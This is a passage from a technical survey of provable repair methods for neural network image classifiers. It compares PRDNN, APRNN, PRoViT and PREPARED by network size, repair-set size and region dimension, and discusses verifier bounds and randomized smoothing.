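Reusing enclosures helps even more, since computing them often takes the most computation in a region repair. Suppose a team has repaired the fog line for street signs and later wants to repair a snow line for traffic lights. The snow repair may break the fog repair, but the team can prevent this by adding the constraints for the stored fog enclosures to the new LP, without analyzing the fog line again. The team can also use the same enclosures to guarantee another head on the same backbone for the same images.

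However, a single update to the backbone leaves every head without a guarantee until someone recomputes the enclosures. A vendor that updates the backbone regularly could keep the old version available while clients recheck their heads, but it would have to run two backbones during that time.

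## The sizes of network, repair set and region reached

A repair has three sizes: the number of parameters in the network, the number of images in the repair set, and the dimension of the region that the guarantee covers. The largest repair by one measure is often small by another. More parameters slow down every run of the network and every bound on its features, more images add inequalities to the linear program, and more dimensions multiply the number of corners and linear pieces or loosen the enclosure.

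Regions also differ in width. A fog line has only one dimension, but its two ends can differ by 100 brightness steps in many pixels. The boxes that PREPARED repaired have thousands of dimensions but vary by at most one step in each.

### Listed images on ImageNet networks

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested PRDNN on SqueezeNet, a compact convolutional network for ImageNet. They kept only the output units for nine classes. The resulting network had 727,626 parameters and 93.6% accuracy on ordinary photographs of those classes. The repair images came from Natural Adversarial Examples, a collection of photographs that ImageNet networks often mislabel. It contains 752 images of the nine classes, of which the network labeled 18.6% correctly.

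PRDNN edits one layer at a time, so it was run separately on each of the ten layers with weights. With 100, 200 or 400 images, it found a repair in every layer. With all 752 images, it found one in seven layers, proved that two others had none, and ran out of time on the remaining one. The table compares the single-layer repair that lost the least accuracy with fine-tuning of the whole network at two batch sizes.

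| Images | PRDNN drawdown | PRDNN time | Fine-tuning drawdown | Fine-tuning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 points | 1.7 min | 8.2–10.2 points | 5–9 min |
| 200 | 1.1 | 2.8 min | 9.6 | 12–27 min |
| 400 | 5.1 | 4.8 min | 11.1–13.8 | 34–69 min |
| 752 | 5.3 | 8.5 min | 13.4–15.4 | 82–153 min |

These drawdown figures are rough because the drawdown set had only about 500 photographs, so one percentage point is about five photographs. Picking the best of ten layers on the same photographs also favors PRDNN. Trying all ten layers one after another took 15 minutes for 100 images and over four hours for 752.

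With 400 images, repairs of the later layers consistently lost less accuracy than repairs of the earlier ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest focusing on later layers when repairing ImageNet networks, though they tested only one such network.

Computing derivatives took much of PRDNN's time on SqueezeNet. The linear program for an inner layer needs the derivative of each logit with respect to each weight in that layer, for every image. A head-only repair avoids this work because the derivative of a logit with respect to its own class's weights is the feature vector, which one run of the backbone produces.

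Tao and colleagues used APRNN on much larger networks, ResNet152 with 60.2 million parameters and VGG19 with 143.7 million. Each repair set had 50 images that the network misclassified, either natural adversarial examples or photographs with artificial fog of medium severity.

| Network | Repair set | Time | Drawdown | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 50 natural adversarial examples | 2,935 s | 1.33 points | |
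| VGG19 | 50 natural adversarial examples | 3,671 s | 0.72 | |
| ResNet152 | 50 foggy photographs | 2,666 s | 1.32 | 19.00 points |
| VGG19 | 50 foggy photographs | 1,918 s | 0.02 | 23.00 |

PRDNN ran out of memory on all four repairs. The generalization images were the same 50 photographs with lighter or heavier fog, an easier test than the unseen photographs in PRoViT's experiments. Tao and colleagues had no generalization set for the natural adversarial examples because those images share no fault.

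APRNN's repairs edited a convolutional layer in ResNet152's last block and a fully connected layer in VGG19's final classifier block. The layers before the edited one stayed fixed, but the edited layer was not necessarily the head. On the same two networks, PRoViT's head-only LP lost 11.28 and 1.03 points with 2,000 images. APRNN lost less, but with a fortieth as many images, so the comparison doesn't show which layer is better to edit.

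For repairs of listed images, PRoViT has reached both the largest network and the largest repair set. Its head-only LP repaired 10,000 images on ViT-L/32, which has about 307 million parameters, in under an hour. This is 200 times as many images as APRNN repaired in a similar time. None of these results on large networks covers a region.

Inner-layer repair also suits transformers less well. Tao and colleagues edited the second of three layers in small digit-recognition networks that use GELU, the activation function in most transformers. Correcting one foggy digit lowered accuracy on ordinary digits by 0.05 points, and correcting 100 lowered it by 42.21 points. Correcting 100 digits lowered accuracy by 25.28 points with Hardswish, which is curved between −3 and 3 and linear elsewhere, and by 1.28 points in a ReLU network of the same shape. Repairing only the head avoids this problem because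 no activation function follows the head.

### Exact repair over lines and planes

PRDNN's region experiments used far smaller networks. In the line experiments, Sotoudeh and Thakur took a three-layer digit classifier with about 90,000 parameters and required the correct label along 10 to 100 fog lines. They repaired either the head or the layer before it. The table cells show drawdown and generalization, both in points, and time.

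| Lines | Corners | Head | Layer before the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,730 | 5.7 / 32.1 / 1.7 s | 1.3 / 30.7 / 115 s |
| 25 | 4,314 | 5.5 / 38.3 / 3.7 s | 1.8 / 35.5 / 166 s |
| 50 | 8,354 | 5.9 / 44.5 / 8.0 s | 2.6 / 38.3 / 269 s |
| 100 | 16,024 | 5.9 / 46.0 / 18.4 s | 2.4 / 42.9 / 656 s |

Repairing the head was much faster, since it has about a tenth as many weights as the layer before it. But it lost more accuracy on clear digits, whereas repairing later layers worked better on SqueezeNet. Finding the linear pieces of all 100 lines took one second.

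Fine-tuning sometimes did better on both measures. With one learning rate, it lost 3.2 points and gained 60.0 when trained on points sampled from the 100 lines, and took 1.6 seconds. With another it lost 31.4 points, and in one run on 50 lines it got stuck and lost 85.2 points. Even when it does well, fine-tuning gives no guarantee between the sampled points.

In the plane experiment on the aircraft collision-avoidance network, Sotoudeh and Thakur chose ten two-dimensional slices of the input space that contained violations of a safety property, and repaired the last layer in 21.2 seconds. This layer has 50 inputs and five outputs, which gives it 255 weights and biases, and these had to satisfy the requirements at more than 150,000 corners. No other layer had a repair, although the inner layers have about ten times as many weights.

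The repaired network kept the correct answer on all 5,466 sampled inputs in the drawdown set and corrected 5,176 of 5,466 violations outside the repair set. Fine-tuning ran for over an hour without finishing, and it increased the number of errors on its own sampled repair points from three to 181.

### Regions with more dimensions

APRNN doesn't list linear pieces, so it can handle more dimensions. It took 59 seconds to repair a nine-layer network with 150,210 parameters on five of the polytopes spanned by rotated copies of a foggy 8.

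PRDNN couldn't handle these polytopes, so Tao and colleagues gave it 3,187 two-dimensional pieces from inside them, with 12,394 distinct corners. It repaired all the pieces in 3,834 seconds, but the full polytopes still contained misclassified images.

The aircraft network gave a similar result. The specification covered 24 five-dimensional boxes, each with sides of 0.05. PRDNN repaired 1,368 points sampled from the boxes, but the repaired network still violated the specification elsewhere in them. APRNN repaired the boxes themselves in 56 seconds. After this repair, the network violated the safety property on 0.60% of 284 million sampled inputs that had been safe, and satisfied it on all 169,625 sampled inputs outside the boxes that had violated it.

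Tao and colleagues then repaired the aircraft network over its whole valid input space. They divided the space into boxes with sides of 0.13 and cut each box into 120 simplices, the simplest five-dimensional polytopes, which have six corners each compared with a box's 32. APRNN makes the network affine over each polytope, so smaller polytopes leave it more freedom to change slope from one to the next. Repairing all 27,600 simplices took 102 seconds, and the repaired network provably satisfies all five of its safety properties. Proving this for an image classifier would be far harder, since even an image of a handwritten digit has 784 inputs instead of five.

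The number of corners limits the size of the boxes that can be repaired around images. On a three-layer digit network, Tao and colleagues let some pixels vary by up to 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps. The largest box, with 16 varying pixels, took 13,193 seconds on average. They also divided the image into groups of pixels that change together, so that the whole image could vary while the region kept few dimensions. The largest of these regions had 14 groups, or 16,384 corners, and took 18,552 seconds. Accuracy on ordinary digits fell by less than one percentage point in every case.

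All of APRNN's region repairs changed inner layers, so none of them had a frozen backbone.

PREPARED comes closest to combining a large network with a region guarantee. It repaired 50 boxes on a TinyImageNet network of 51.9 million parameters by changing only the head. This network is easier to bound than its parameter count suggests. It matches a common seven-layer design for certified training on 56-by-56-pixel images, in which one fully connected layer holds about 51.4 million of the parameters. Bound propagation usually loses precision with depth, and ViT-B/16, with 87 million parameters, is deeper, with 12 encoder layers of several operations each.

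PRDNN, APRNN, PREPARED and ProRepair have no reported region guarantee on a full ImageNet network. Chi and colleagues' PatchPro gives guarantees over boxes around high-dimensional images, but it adds new networks instead of editing late layers. The largest network with a region guarantee from last-layer repair is therefore the TinyImageNet network.

### How far verifiers can bound a backbone

A region repair on a larger backbone needs an enclosure of the backbone's features. The yearly competition for neural network verifiers is a good guide to what current tools can bound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 24 main benchmarks. Each tool could use a GPU with 24 GB of memory.

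The competition's two vision transformers have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, two or three layers, and 4 or 16 image patches, and they label about 60% of CIFAR10 test images correctly. ViT-B/16 has 196 patches and over 1,100 times as many parameters. The largest model in DINOv3, a family of vision backbones that Meta released in 2025 for use with frozen weights, has about 6.7 billion parameters.

The small transformers are also easier to bound per parameter, because their designers replaced layer normalization with batch normalization, which is affine after training. The competition requires a proof, within 100 seconds per image, that no change of up to 1/255 per pixel alters the label.

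The largest network in the competition is VGG16, with 138 million parameters. Its 18 properties allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528 pixel values, so much of the benchmark concerns the dimension of the region. In PREPARED's experiments, computing feature bounds for VGG16 ran out of memory.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with repeated splitting of the region or of individual units' states. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, searches for counterexamples and then applies linear bounds once, without splitting. The table compares the two tools, and "refuted" means that the tool found an input that violates the property.

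| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Properties | α,β-CROWN proved / refuted | SuperSimple proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 / 47 | 54 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 180 | 25 / 127 | 21 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 / 33 | 0 |
| Image generators with a checking network | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 / 12 | 0 |

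The CIFAR-100 row partly reflects the choice of images, since the benchmark's designers excluded those that plain linear bounds could verify. Still, splitting proved 127 properties that SuperSimple's bounds could not. PREPARED uses a single enclosure per region, without splitting it, so the enclosure can be too loose for a repair even on a network that a verifier can handle.

The image generators show the value of a low-dimensional region. Their networks have up to 68 million parameters, and some contain vision transformers, but only five numbers vary. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 properties, but Ladner and colleagues give one total for all eight networks, so it isn't clear how many of the proofs are for the largest ones. Only one number varies along a fog line, so splitting the line into short segments and enclosing the features of each is the most promising way to get a region guarantee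 on a full ImageNet backbone. The repair experiments above don't try this.

A verifier checks a known head, so it can focus on the few logit differences that matter and split only where they are close to zero. An enclosure for repair has to hold for heads that the linear program (LP) hasn't chosen yet. A loop like the one that Goldberger and colleagues tried on the aircraft network can avoid this problem. The LP finds a head for a finite list of images, the verifier checks the whole region with that head, and any misclassified image it finds is added to the list. If the verifier proves the property, the repair is sound without an enclosure of all the features. Better verifiers make the loop more practical than it was in 2020, but it can't work on networks that they cannot analyze.

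Certified training makes networks easier to bound but less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include newer seven-layer networks trained this way. The better of the two for TinyImageNet labels 41.89% of test images correctly, and 28.35% provably stay correct when each pixel changes by up to 1/255. The corresponding figures for the network that PREPARED repaired are 28.85% and 20.46%. Even on these newer networks, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 test properties, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each. On 60 properties chosen to span the range of difficulty, α,β-CROWN proved 27 and refuted 11, while SuperSimple proved none.

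For comparison, DeiT labels 81.742% of ImageNet photographs correctly, with five times as many classes. Tightly bounded backbones today are therefore much less accurate, and training for tight bounds changes the backbone the user started with.

### Randomized smoothing as a probabilistic substitute

Some methods avoid bounding the backbone by accepting a small chance of error. The best known for image classifiers is randomized smoothing. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image x and runs the network on many such noisy copies. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the network gives most often.

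Suppose the network gives the correct label to a noisy copy with probability p, where p is greater than one half. Now shift the image by some change δ. The noise distribution shifts with it, and the correct label loses the most probability if the noisy images with that label fill exactly one side of a hyperplane perpendicular to δ. In that worst case the new probability is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the change. This stays above one half, and the smoothed classifier keeps the correct label, as long as

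‖δ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this bound in 2019. The argument doesn't depend on the network's architecture or size, so it also applies to a vision transformer with billions of parameters. They applied the bound to a 50-layer ImageNet network and certified that it classifies 49% of test images correctly under any change of length up to 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

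The certificate is probabilistic because the probability p is unknown and has to be estimated by sampling. If the network labels all 100,000 noisy copies correctly, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius is 3.81σ, or about 0.95 for σ = 0.25.

That radius is too small to cover the boxes used elsewhere in this field. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a corner of the box with radius 1/255 is √150,528/255, or about 1.52, from the center. Covering the box with 100,000 samples requires σ of at least 0.4, and noise this strong hides most of the detail in a photograph. Smoothing also gives no guarantee for a whole fog line unless the certified balls around a series of points on it together cover the line.

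Freezing the backbone would reduce the computation needed to combine smoothing with a repair. The features of the noisy copies don't depend on the head, so a program can compute them once and reuse them for every new head. Storing 768 features for each of 100,000 copies takes about 307 megabytes per photograph. The repair LP can treat some noisy copies as repair images. Fifty photographs with 200 noisy copies each make 10,000 images, a number PRoViT has already handled. The certificate would need a fresh set of noisy copies, because the LP has fitted the head to the first set. PRoViT's experiments don't test smoothing combined with repair.

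The result would still be weaker than a region repair. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the repaired network itself, and has a small chance of being wrong for each image. The smoothed classifier also has to run the backbone many times for each prediction.

Conformal prediction, another probabilistic approach, uses the errors on sampled inputs to predict how often a bound will fail on new ones. Two verifiers in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, include it. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV's version scales better to larger networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees. A repair needs every image in the region to meet the specification, so a bound that holds for 99.9% of sampled images doesn't establish the enclosure premise.

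### The largest repairs side by side

The table lists the largest repairs in each category. A region dimension of 0 means that the guarantee covers only the listed images.

| Method | Network | Parameters | Repair set | Region dimension | What the repair edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN | SqueezeNet, nine classes | 0.73 million | 752 images | 0 | One layer (seven of ten work) |
| APRNN | ResNet152 | 60.2 million | 50 images | 0 | A late convolutional layer |
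| APRNN | VGG19 | 143.7 million | 50 images | 0 | A late fully connected layer |
| PRoViT | ViT-L/32 | 307 million | 10,000 images | 0 | Head |
| PRDNN | Digit classifier | 0.09 million | 100 lines | 1 | Head, or the layer before it |
| PRDNN | Aircraft network | 0.013 million | 10 planes | 2 | Head |
| APRNN | Aircraft network | 0.013 million | 27,600 simplices (whole input space) | 5 | Weights or biases in every layer |
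| APRNN | Digit classifier, nine layers | 0.15 million | 5 polytopes | At most 6 | Weights or biases in every layer |
| APRNN | Digit classifier, three layers | 0.09 million | 1 box | 16 | First two layers and the last layer's biases |
| PREPARED | CIFAR10 network | 17.2 million | 50 boxes | 3,072 | Head |
| PREPARED | TinyImageNet network | 51.9 million | 50 boxes | 9,408 | Head |
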